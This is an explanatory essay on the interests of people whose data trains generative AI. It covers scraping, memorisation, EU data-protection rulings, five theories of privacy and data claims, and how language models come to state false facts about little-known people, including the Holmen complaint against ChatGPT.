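# Which interests of the people in training data should AI training protect?

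## How data about people enters a model

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or sound. A developer gathers an enormous collection of writing, pictures and recordings and trains a model on it, adjusting the model's numerical parameters until it predicts or produces similar material well. Nearly all of the collection came from people, and much of it describes living people. Lawyers use the term "data subject" for a living person whom a piece of data is about. The term also covers authors whose work reveals or identifies them.

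The most familiar worry is leakage, in which a model reveals private information to a stranger. But people in training data may have interests beyond confidentiality. They may want a model to describe them correctly and not to degrade them. They may also want to keep their voice, face or drawing style to themselves, or to have a say in how others use the material. Whether such wishes should bind a developer during training, or only once the finished model produces something, depends partly on how the data enters the model.

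### The people in the data

This section uses three invented people as examples. The first is a nurse who, in 2015, posted for months on a public forum for carers about her brother's epilepsy, including when it began, which drugs failed, and how he lost his job at a bakery. She used a username and wrote partly about herself. She chose to publish the posts, but her brother had no part in that decision.

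The second is a private man whose name appears in four items on a local newspaper's website. He testified at a fraud trial, complained about a bus route, finished a half-marathon and sang in a choir. Hardly anything else about him is online. As with the nurse's brother, others wrote about him, but in his case the writers were strangers doing their job.

The third is an illustrator who posts her signed ink drawings on her own site. Other illustrators recognise her style at a glance. The drawings reveal little about her life, but they identify her almost as reliably as her name does.

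Chatbots create two more positions, the user and the third party. Suppose the nurse, ten years after her forum posts, pastes her brother's hospital letter into a chatbot and asks what a drug does. As a user, she can at least look for a settings page. Her brother is a third party who does not know the message exists.

### Collection

In *Generative AI and data protection*, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) divides the life of a generative model into data collection, training and application. It helps to treat the stored model as a separate stage between training and application, because a stored file of parameters raises a legal question by itself.

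Much of the material comes from web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, describes the process in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer or its contractor decides what to collect, copies the pages with software, removes duplicates and stray code, and stores the rest in a usable format. Typical sources are news sites, social media, discussion forums and blogs. Some crawlers follow every link they find, so a crawl that starts from a short list of addresses can cover a large portion of the web, and the company running it may know only vaguely whose data it holds.

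Conversations with chatbots are another source. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* warns that developers can use what people type into chatbots for further training, and notes that OpenAI let users opt out only after the Italian authority intervened. EU regulators distinguish first-party data, which a company collects from the person concerned, from third-party data, which it gets elsewhere. By that definition, the hospital letter is third-party data about the brother, even though the nurse included it in her own message. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) disclosed that it had been in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

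At this stage, people mostly lose track of a copy of their data. If the nurse deleted her posts, the scraped version would remain, and she would probably never hear of it. One of the EDPB's worked examples is close to her case. A developer scrapes forums and social media going back twenty years, and the data contain no direct identifiers but may come from millions of people. Because writing to each of them would take disproportionate effort, the developer may post a notice on its own website instead, provided it also takes protective measures. In the EDPB's contrasting example, the developer has the names and email addresses of a closed group of 5,000 people and must tell each of them individually.

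### Training and memorisation

To train a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are fragments usually shorter than a word, and turns each into a number. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Most of what the model learns from one forum post is general, such as spelling, grammar and how carers talk about side effects. But a model can also become able to reproduce particular items from its training data, which researchers call memorisation.

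Repetition strongly affects which items a model memorises. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same English corpus, but added texts such as invented biographies and real court cases to the training data of one model in each pair. They inserted each text between zero and 256 times and varied the size of the corpus. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to everything else, so a password that appeared once in a small corpus was memorised better than the same password in a large one. Models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. The largest corpus held 500 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion used to train a commercial model such as Llama 3.

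*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models for facts about 200 real people by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to the true fact than to invented alternatives. Memorisation rose with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model.

A model is therefore unlikely to memorize the nurse's thread word for word, since it appears only once among trillions of words. But a model can reveal traits without repeating sentences. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the speakers' personas. The private man's four news items will affect the model only slightly, if at all, unless other sites copied them. The illustrator's best-known drawings may circulate in hundreds of copies. If repetition affects images as it does text, which neither study tested, a model is more likely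 to memorize those drawings than anything about the nurse or the private man.

### The stored model and its output

When training ends, the developer has a file of parameters, which it can run, license, or publish. Nobody can open that file and delete a paragraph about the nurse's brother. The EDPB accepts that, with present techniques, a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. A decision about someone's data therefore becomes hard to reverse once the model is stored, even if the file never harms anyone while in storage.

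Most harm that other people can see occurs when a model produces output. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often three open models with public training data repeat that data to someone who is not trying to extract it. It compared a standard extraction attack, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a real training document to continue, with prompts made of ordinary sentences that do not occur in the training data. The attack yielded between 4 and 57 times as much near-verbatim training text as the ordinary sentences. After ordinary sentences, at most 3 in 10,000 outputs were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 under attack. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as under attack, but most of it was boilerplate such as software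 licences and templates.

That is fairly reassuring for someone like the nurse, although a small rate still means many cases when a billion people use chatbots. It is less reassuring for the private man, because a chatbot can attach a false claim to his name without having memorised anything, an error known as hallucination. It may also find his news items through a web search while answering, so his data reaches the output without passing through training. Ruschemeier notes that output can also concern people who were never in the training data, for instance when a model generates a name that happens to belong to someone.

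### What secrecy would leave out

Even if a developer could guarantee that its models never revealed a private fact from their training data, the nurse would still have a complaint. She objects that a company made a product out of posts she wrote for other carers. The guarantee might not cover those posts anyway, because they were public. Her brother might well care about secrecy, but he lost most of it when she posted about him.

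The news items about the private man contain no secrets. If a chatbot calls him the fraudster in a trial where he was a witness, it discloses nothing, but it harms him more than reciting the article word for word would. The illustrator wants as many people as possible to see her drawings, but she objects to a stranger being able to type her name and receive a new picture in her style.

A stricter developer might keep all data about these three people out of training, public or not. That would satisfy the nurse and might largely satisfy the illustrator. It would do little for the man, because a model that was never trained on the four news items about him can still produce an answer about him, based on even less information.

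### How EU data-protection law is built

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that comes up most often in these disputes, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Whoever decides why and how to use such data, called the controller, must use it fairly and openly, collect it for a stated purpose and keep to that purpose, take no more than the purpose requires, and keep the data accurate. Every use also needs a legal ground from a fixed list. Consent is on the list, but AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interest against those of the people concerned. Using health data, such as the brother's diagnosis, also requires a special exception. People have the right to find out what a company holds about them, to demand correction or erasure, and in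 some situations to object to the use of their data.

EU data protection law also covers personal data that is public. Posting on an open web page is not consent to scraping, as the EDPB explains, even if the website has no robots.txt file telling crawlers to stay away. Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer services to people inside it. The law does not cover anonymous information, so lawyers have argued at length over whether a model's parameters count as anonymous.

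### Does a trained model contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models contain no personal data. Its first argument is that a model holds tokens, which are often only fragments of words. The name "Mia Müller" is nowhere in the model, which has only fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" and parameters that make the second likely to follow the first. On this argument, those parameters reflect a pattern of the German language rather than a fact about a woman. The EU's Court of Justice had treated identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each picked out a particular person or a person's property, which the paper argues word fragments do not do.

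The authority then addressed the objection that researchers had extracted personal details from such models. It argued that a plausible detail in the output may match the training data by coincidence. It also argued that deliberate extraction takes expertise, money and access to the original data for checking, and that under EU case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

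Five months later, the EDPB took a different view in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting someone's data from it or of getting that data through queries, on purpose or not, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities must assess each model separately. A model that a developer has tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, for example, cannot be anonymous.

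This disagreement affects what the private man can demand. The HmbBfDI and the EDPB agree that the GDPR governs the training itself and any output about him. If a chatbot calls him a fraudster, the HmbBfDI's view lets him demand correction or erasure of the chatbot's inputs and outputs, but gives him no claim against the model. It also allows a company to use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. In the EDPB's view, a model that retains personal data is itself subject to the GDPR, and unlawful training may count against its later use.

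The argument from tokens would apply equally to any computer file, which also breaks a name into pieces that mean nothing separately. What matters is whether someone can put the name and the fact back together. Hamburg's authority anticipated this objection, replying that no key exists which would restore the complete training data from a model. That is true, but the man is asking about one record, and Staufer's method is designed to detect such single associations between a person and a fact. Ruschemeier adds that popular language models keep producing identifying information, whether by design or by accident, so nobody can assume that they are anonymous. The authority's point about effort is stronger, at least for verbatim text, because ordinary prompts rarely reproduced such text. The law firm Vischer (2024) took a middle position, arguing that the prompt is the means of identification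 and that whether anyone is likely to use it depends on the application.

By 2026 regulators had moved further from Hamburg's answer without adopting the opposite one. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation that started from the premise that models can reproduce personal information verbatim. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a consultation draft. The draft follows recent case law in holding that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. It also weakens the argument from effort. One may generally presume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence that they are likely to break it. The EDPB also finds that most known re-identification techniques need few resources, and it expects AI agents to reduce those needs further.

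The draft also contains a test that avoids the puzzle about tokens. It compares two versions of a model, one trained with the nurse's posts and one without. Someone describes her brother to both and asks about his health. If both versions guess epilepsy equally well, the guess rests on knowledge about people in general. If only the version trained with the posts can guess it, that model relates to him. Wei and colleagues ran essentially this comparison with their planted biographies, on models small enough to train twice. Training a leading commercial model a second time would be prohibitively expensive, and the EDPB allows other evidence, such as tracing how the model made the inference or showing that general knowledge would have been enough.

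The legal classification of memorised information is still unsettled. *Beyond Disclosure* (November 2026) lists it among the questions that existing data-protection frameworks do not answer directly.

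## Why people have claims over data about them

The nurse, her brother, the private man and the illustrator all object to something, but an objection alone does not give anyone a claim on a developer. A biographer, for example, may publish things that the subject dislikes. A claim requires a reason why data about a person remains partly that person's business after other people have it. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have proposed at least five such reasons. Who has the claim depends on the reason, and the nurse's forum thread is a good test case because she wrote it, her brother is its subject, and it may affect people neither of them has met.

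### Personality

*The Right to Privacy* (1890) gives the oldest modern account. Warren and Brandeis, two Boston lawyers, were alarmed by gossip columns and by cameras fast enough to photograph people without their knowledge. They started from the fact that courts already stopped strangers from publishing someone's private letter or diary, however dull. In their example, a man writes to his son that he did not dine with his wife on a certain day. Nobody who gets hold of the letter may print either the letter or that fact. In a case that Prince Albert brought, the court had even forbidden a printed description of etchings that he and Queen Victoria had made for their own pleasure.

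That practice is the first premise, and the second is that the usual legal explanations do not fit it. Copyright covers the wording of the letter but not the fact of the missed dinner. Ordinary property law protects profits, while the letter-writer wants peace of mind. A stranger with a camera has made no contract and accepted no trust. Labour does not explain the protection either, since behaving decently at home can take more effort than painting a picture. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts had really been protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the same protection must extend to a person's appearance, sayings, acts and family relations.

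They also limit the right. It does not prevent the publication of matters of public interest, and it ends when the person publishes the facts or consents to their publication. Circulating something for a restricted purpose does not count as publishing it. Publishers cannot defend themselves by showing that the facts are true, because the wrong is in exposing them.

This helps the nurse little, because she posted her thread on a page that anyone could open. She might compare herself to the surgeon in an 1825 case that the article cites. He lectured at a London hospital, and the court let his pupils write down every word for their own information but not publish the notes for profit. However, his lectures were only for admitted pupils. Her brother has a stronger claim, because he neither published anything nor agreed to the thread. But his complaint is about exposure, and training a model on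 the thread does not in itself show it to the public. He can direct the complaint at his sister, or at a developer whose model repeats the diagnosis to a stranger.

A right to privacy that ends on publication leaves most scraped text unprotected. One reply is that this limit does not follow from Warren and Brandeis's argument for the right. They took the limit from the law of literary and artistic property, after denying that the right was based on property. If the law is protecting a person, it is hard to see why writing a few posts to fellow carers should permanently end that protection.

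### Informational self-determination

West Germany's census law of 1982 required residents to state, among other things, their religion, their main source of income and how they travelled to work. Those who refused could be fined. Officials could use the answers to correct the civil registers, and could pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions on condition that lawmakers added safeguards, but struck down the rules on correcting registers and sharing records for administrative purposes.

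The court reasoned that computers had made it possible to store a record indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with others into a nearly complete profile, while the person concerned had too little control over the profile's accuracy or use. It also reasoned that people who suspect the authorities will record their presence at a demonstration may stay at home, and that a democracy depends on citizens who take part. The court concluded that people must have the authority, in principle, to decide on the disclosure and use of data about them, and named this right informational self-determination.

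Warren and Brandeis were concerned with exposure, but the German right also covers what others do with data once they have it. The court added that no data can be considered insignificant any longer, because a harmless detail may become revealing when combined with others. The right would therefore cover even the private man's half-marathon. When the state compels people to supply data, lawmakers must also specify in advance what officials may use it for, and officials must keep to those uses. Data-protection lawyers call this rule purpose limitation.

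The right is not absolute. The court said that personal data "mirrors social reality", so nobody has exclusive rights to the facts about themselves, and a clear and proportionate law can restrict the right if an overriding public interest justifies it. The court also relaxed purpose limitation for statistics, because nobody can list all the uses of a census in advance. In return, officials must keep the records confidential and anonymize them as early as possible, so that no citizen becomes a "mere information object".

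On this account, the nurse has a claim even though her posts were public, because she chose to tell other carers, not to supply a software company. Her brother has a claim too, though neither has a veto. A developer could argue that training resembles statistics, since it looks for patterns across millions of texts and serves purposes that nobody can list in advance. That argument has some merit, but the court made its exception for public tasks with a basis in statute, and a company that scrapes forums for a commercial product usually has neither a public task nor a statutory basis. The judges were also ruling only on a state that compels people to answer. EU data-protection legislation has since extended the right to cover companies that copy what people posted freely.

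If people have the authority to decide, someone has to ask them, and they have to be able to answer sensibly. The American law professor Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for rules that leave each person to weigh the costs and benefits of every use of their data. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that consent under such rules is often not meaningful. The costs also build up over many disclosures, so judging each one separately gives the wrong answer. But a law that forbids certain uses whatever people want denies them a choice even more directly. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarises a later article in which Solove argues that even perfectly rational people would fail at managing their own privacy because it "does not scale". The nurse would have to answer every developer, for every new model, about posts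 from 2015 that she hardly remembers.

This objection is more damaging to consent forms than to the 1983 judgment. Because citizens cannot see what happens inside a computer system, the court did not leave them to manage by themselves. It called for duties to inform people and to delete data, and for independent data protection officers. Solove has since suggested a compromise in *Murky Consent*: consent would give a company only a weak and restricted licence, and the law would set limits that consent could not remove. So self-determination can survive the objection, but mainly as duties on whoever holds the data.

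### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that clearer privacy policies cannot fix a consent system that expects people to understand every relevant fact when they agree. She proposes asking instead which flows of information suit which setting. She had already named this theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004).

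*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates the argument that people have a claim that information about them should flow according to the legitimate norms of each social setting. In settings such as medicine, education and friendship, these norms govern who may tell what to whom, and on what terms. People have this claim because the norms usually reflect a settled compromise between different interests and help each setting serve its own purposes. Patients who expect their doctor to gossip, for example, will lie or stay away. Anyone who starts a flow that breaks the norms therefore owes a justification.

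A full description of an information flow specifies five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, or the terms on which the information passes. Consent is one transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, purchase, reciprocity and legal compulsion. Nissenbaum blames incomplete descriptions for the common belief that anyone may take whatever is visible in public. Ten people who each notice what is in a shopper's trolley on a different day are not equivalent to one company that records the contents on all ten days. Here is the nurse's thread under the five parameters.

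| Parameter | The forum in 2015 | Scraping for training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother, and the nurse herself | The same two people |
| Sender | The nurse | The forum's server, responding to a crawler |
| Recipient | Other carers, and anyone else who opens the page | A developer or its contractor |
| Information type | A diagnosis, failed drugs, a lost job | The same, alongside data about millions of others |
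| Transmission principle | Offered freely to people who share their own experience in return | Copied without notice or permission, for commercial use |

The sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed, which is enough for a presumption against the scraping. The next step is to compare the old and new flows of information in terms of people's interests, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Carers who know that companies copy the forum may write less frankly, and the forum is useful because its posts are frank. But a model trained on thousands of such threads may be able to explain a drug's side effects to a carer in the middle of the night, which is close to what the forum is for. Weighing these effects would take evidence about how carers behave.

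The nurse may also have broken a norm. Her brother probably expected her to keep what he told her about his seizures within the family. If so, the first inappropriate flow of information happened when she shared it, before any crawler collected it.

The five parameters describe how information moves, so they fit scraping better than training. Once the developer has the text, training a model on it does not send it to anyone new. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded".

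A more basic worry is that norms may only record custom, which often suits the powerful. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call the idea of a settled compromise naive. The reply is that custom creates only a presumption in its favor, which can be overturned by comparing interests, values and purposes.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks this comparison is itself a weakness. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis predicts that if judges applied the theory in court, it would favour the side with more money and litigation experience, usually the company, because so many of its parts are open to argument. When a practice is new, for instance, the judge first has to find an older one to compare it with. A developer would say that scraping a forum is like indexing it for a search engine, which forum users have long put up with. The nurse would say it is like a salesman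 taking notes at a support group. Diamantis does not defend a rival theory and accepts that all the others may be worse.

The criticism applies more to the verdict than to the five-part description. Nissenbaum's method is good at showing that something changes when forum posts become training data, but much less reliable at showing whether the change is wrong. The method may also weaken over time, because scraping forums will become the custom if developers do it for long enough.

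### Labour and property

Another approach treats the thread as something the nurse made. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. Someone who works on a thing that nobody owns makes it theirs, provided that they leave enough, and as good, for others. By this argument, the nurse worked on her thread for months and produced something valuable to a developer, who took it without paying. The developer therefore owes her payment, or at least should have agreed terms with her.

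The modern version relies more on economics than on natural rights. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed it in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* and later developed it with the economist Glen Weyl and others. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies treat user data as capital, as if they had created it themselves by observing willing people. They argue that this overlooks users' part in producing the data, gives users less reason to contribute, and distributes the gains unequally, and that treating data at least partly as labour could restore a working market. In a shorter version for Brookings, they suggest that paid data work might also provide income and meaning where traditional occupations disappear. Lanier and Weyl have also called their programme "data dignity", though its main concern is economic.

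This account bases claims on labour, so it gives the nurse a claim but not her brother. His illness supplied the subject, but having seizures is not work. The private man has no claim either, because a reporter wrote the news items about him. The claim would belong to the reporter or the newspaper, even though the man stands to lose most from a false version.

The nurse's own claim may not be worth much either. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, points out that any one person's data is "essentially valueless", which leaves that person with almost no bargaining power. Suppose the nurse's thread is 20,000 tokens long and the training set contains 15 trillion, as Llama 3's did. Her share is one part in 750 million. If the developer set aside a billion dollars for contributors and divided it in proportion to the length of their text, she would receive about $1.33.

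Supporters of the labour account can reply that a single factory worker is easy to replace too, which is one reason factory workers formed unions. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues propose a "data labor movement", along with more competition and regulation. Viljoen doubts the comparison, because people who supply data are scattered, do not think of themselves as a group, and feel nothing when a company collects it, which makes them hard to organise. Payment would also put the most pressure on the people who most need the money. And people would have to accept a price before anyone knew how the data would be used. Those who tagged their friends in photos in 2009 could not have known that companies would be using the photos for police face recognition ten years later.

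The nurse may still have a claim even if the figure is only $1.33, because a small amount can still be owed to her, and collective bargaining might raise it. But no payment of a likely size would answer her objection to the product itself.

### The relational account

Salomé Viljoen, a legal scholar, starts from a person who has supplied no data. In one of her examples, a former gang member called Adam regrets his past. He uploads photos of his tattoos to a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and uses the photos to develop a tattoo-recognition system, which the police use to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his photos willingly, and the system does what he hoped it would, but Ben never dealt with the company.

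Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company that collects his data vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben, who share a feature, horizontal. Viljoen argues that technology companies collect data mainly to learn about, and act on, people who resemble those who supplied it. These people gain or lose whether or not they supplied any data themselves. Rights for contributors cannot represent them, because Adam's right to refuse does not help Ben if Adam does not want to use it. Viljoen concludes that everyone affected has an interest in the data, and that settling their competing interests requires collective, democratic institutions. On this view, using data is wrong when it violates someone's autonomy, and also when it creates or worsens unequal relations between groups.

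In the nurse's case, training could also harm people with epilepsy who never posted anything. A model might learn from thousands of similar threads which phrases or employment gaps tend to go with the condition. An employer who used the model to screen applicants could then reject someone who had told nobody about their epilepsy. That applicant would still have a complaint even if the nurse had agreed to the training and been paid for it. The EDPB's draft test would not cover this complaint either, because it does not count a guess based on general knowledge as relating to the brother. People with epilepsy are just as exposed to such guesses.

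The account can also support training. If the model helped carers and doctors more than it harmed job applicants, people with epilepsy might well vote for it. Viljoen would even accept compulsory data collection for legitimate public purposes, such as health care and clean water, as long as the public has a real say in the terms.

If a group is entitled to decide, it can overrule an individual such as the brother, who may want his seizures left out whatever the benefit to others. Viljoen replies that individuals would keep the right not to be singled out or re-identified from data meant to show population trends. They would also keep control over the use of unique biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, to identify them. She also argues that individual rights conflict with each other. Restricting the collection of data about early pregnancy might protect one woman but prevent another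 from using an app she finds helpful, and some institution has to choose between them.

That is true, but it answers only part of the objection. The rights Viljoen reserves would stop anyone from picking out the brother but would not keep his story out of the training set. A fuller reply could draw on the German court, which also let public interests override the individual's wishes, though only under a clear and proportionate law.

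### Where the verdicts part

Each of the five accounts provides grounds to criticize how the developer treated the thread. They differ more over what would put it right. Suppose the developer writes to the nurse, explains what the model is for, and offers her fifty dollars, and she gives free and informed consent. Suppose also that its filters stop every user from seeing her brother's diagnosis.

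Under the labour account, no complaint remains. Warren and Brandeis would have no complaint against the developer either, because it has exposed nobody. Under informational self-determination, the nurse's brother still has to make his own decision, and his interest has to be weighed against hers, since the months she spent looking after him are part of her life too. For Nissenbaum, the nurse's consent changes the transmission principle, but the recipient is still a company, and the other carers who replied in the thread have not agreed to anything. For Viljoen, the deal makes no difference to the job applicant.

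The accounts also differ on the stage at which the claim applies. Warren and Brandeis's right applies mainly to output, because that is where exposure happens. The German court's right applies from collection onwards and covers training as a use of the data. Nissenbaum's five parameters apply most clearly to collection and output, and would cover training itself only if use were added as a sixth. The labour claim arises when the developer takes the work and trains on it, whatever the model later produces. Viljoen is mostly concerned with how people use the finished model, but she also wants the affected groups to have a part in decisions about collection, because it is late to object once the employer is screening applicants.

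### Which interests follow

Between them, the accounts support several interests besides secrecy, which the following sections examine.

**Accuracy** has its clearest support in the German judgment, which lists lack of control over the accuracy of stored data among the dangers of automatic processing. Warren and Brandeis support it too, but only for private life. They held that a right against any portrayal includes a right against a false one, and left damage to reputation to libel law. The labour account gives the private man no claim to accuracy.

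**Dignity** is the interest in not being degraded or treated as mere material. It follows from the idea of an inviolate personality and from the court's warning against treating people as information objects. Both are close to Kant's argument against using people merely as means. Viljoen's account extends this interest to whole groups.

People's interest in their **voice, face and name** also goes back to Warren and Brandeis, who wanted to stop newspapers from circulating portraits of private people without permission. Viljoen is sceptical of individual rights over data in general but makes an exception for biometric identifiers. An actor who has spent years training their voice can also base a claim on that labour.

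The illustrator's claim over her **style** has weaker support. The right that Warren and Brandeis describe ends at publication, and she published her drawings. A way of drawing is also not obviously information about her. Her claim therefore rests on the labour account and whatever norms illustrators have about borrowing from each other. Demands for **credit and payment** also rest on labour and these norms, though payment rests mostly on labour.

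A **say in what the data is used for** has the broadest support, but the accounts differ on who should have it. Under informational self-determination, it belongs to the person the data is about, and under the labour account, to whoever did the work. Contextual integrity limits what any of these people can permit, because the norms of the setting also protect others. Under the relational account, everyone the data may affect should decide through some collective process. For the nurse's thread, the people with a say could be the brother, the nurse, the other carers on the forum, or people with epilepsy in general, and they may want different things.

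## Accuracy: not being falsely described by a model

People want what a model produces about them to be true and reasonably up to date. The GDPR's accuracy rule, Article 5(1)(d), requires a controller to keep personal data current where necessary and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The right to rectification lets people demand corrections themselves.

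A person's interest in accuracy overlaps with their interest in reputation, but either can be harmed without the other. If a chatbot falsely says the private man has a medical degree, his reputation may improve, but the error could embarrass him at a job interview. A report of a conviction damages someone's reputation even when it is true. Defamation law, which protects reputation, applies only once someone other than the person described has received the statement.

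Confidentiality concerns true facts, so a false statement alone doesn't breach it, but a single sentence can reveal one fact and misstate another. If a chatbot told a stranger that the nurse's brother had had epilepsy since childhood, when it began at thirty, the brother could complain both that the answer exposed his illness and that it got his history wrong.

The interest in accuracy is also modest. It doesn't require a chatbot to have information about anyone, so an answer of "I don't know" satisfies it completely.

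### Four kinds of error

Sometimes the training data is false. Suppose the local newspaper printed the private man's name under the defendant's photograph and corrected the page a day later, after a crawler had copied it. A model may then repeat the mistake. Data can also be true when written but out of date by the time someone asks the model about it. The nurse wrote in 2015 that her brother had lost his job at a bakery, and he may have worked somewhere else ever since.

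In other cases, the model attaches true information about one person to someone else. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot portrayed Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had only reported on, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. Models also invent some false statements entirely.

These errors need different fixes. A newspaper can correct an article, but if the model made the story up, there is no article to correct. Someone reading a chatbot's answer usually can't tell which kind of error it contains.

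### Why models invent facts about little-known people

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues start from an easier task than writing, which is classifying a given sentence as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this, because it assigns a probability to every sentence, and those above a threshold can be counted as valid. They imagine testing the model on a set of sentences, half of them valid and half random errors. They prove that a model that classifies badly must also write errors, at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of misclassification. Models classify spelling well because spelling has patterns, but birthdays follow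 no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday even from a million other people's.

How often a model invents such facts depends on how many of them its training data leaves out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. Suppose a butterfly collector has caught 1,000 specimens, and 200 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. Then roughly one in five of her next catches will be a new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears just once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones that the data never contained. A model fresh from training on text will get at least about that share wrong. With a probability of at least 99%, the exact bound is:

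error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of birthday statements, and s is the share that are single mentions. E is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model is like a weather forecaster whose predicted chance of rain matches how often it rains.

If a training set has 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are single mentions, s is 0.20. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so 2/E is about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015. Ordinary training on text keeps δ small, so it can be treated as zero. Subtracting these terms from s gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a well-calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this example, which is close to that minimum. With only a million statements and the same share of single mentions,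 the guaranteed minimum would fall to about 8%.

The model may memorise some of the facts that are mentioned only once, so it doesn't necessarily get those facts wrong. Single mentions only indicate how much is missing from the training data. The error rate is an average over questions that come up as often as they do in the training data, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect more errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a forerunner of this argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once.

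The four news items about the private man do not give his birthday or job, or show whether he has a criminal record. Some of these facts are easier to guess than a birthday, since a name is a clue to a person's country and generation. That may be one reason invented biographies sound plausible.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know". But people mostly write down a birthday only when they know it, so a model that imitates their writing will rarely give that answer. Developers can change this in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests favor guessing instead. Of ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a random guess at a birthday still earns 1/365 of a point on average.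 They propose telling the model in each question how confident it must be before it answers, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, so an answer with an even chance of being right loses four points on average.

### The Holmen case

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile who has never been accused of a crime, typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT. The answer described him as the father of two boys, aged seven and ten, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court had convicted him of murdering both boys and trying to murder a third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

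Some details in the answer were right: Holmen has three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap was close to the real one. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire," he told the BBC in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, and he was most afraid that someone would believe the story.

Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, took his case to the Norwegian data-protection authority. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) rests on Article 5(1)(d) alone. noyb does not have to show that anyone else read the answer or thought less of Holmen. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and to fine-tune the model (train it further) until it produces accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine.

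Nobody has established where the story came from. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting Holmen's name with a murder. The Decoder asked ChatGPT and four other chatbots the same question and could not reproduce the answer. noyb said the answer had also appeared in other users' accounts, but it did not share the evidence. It published only a screenshot of the answer, not the whole conversation, though it said ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off. Holmen had made several other searches that day, including one for his brother, which produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". noyb conceded to the BBC that these searches might have influenced the answer about him.

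That weakens the case that the model had stored facts about his family. Holmen may have supplied some of them himself, and Trondheim is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian. The complaint about accuracy does not depend on where the true details came from, because the answer was false either way.

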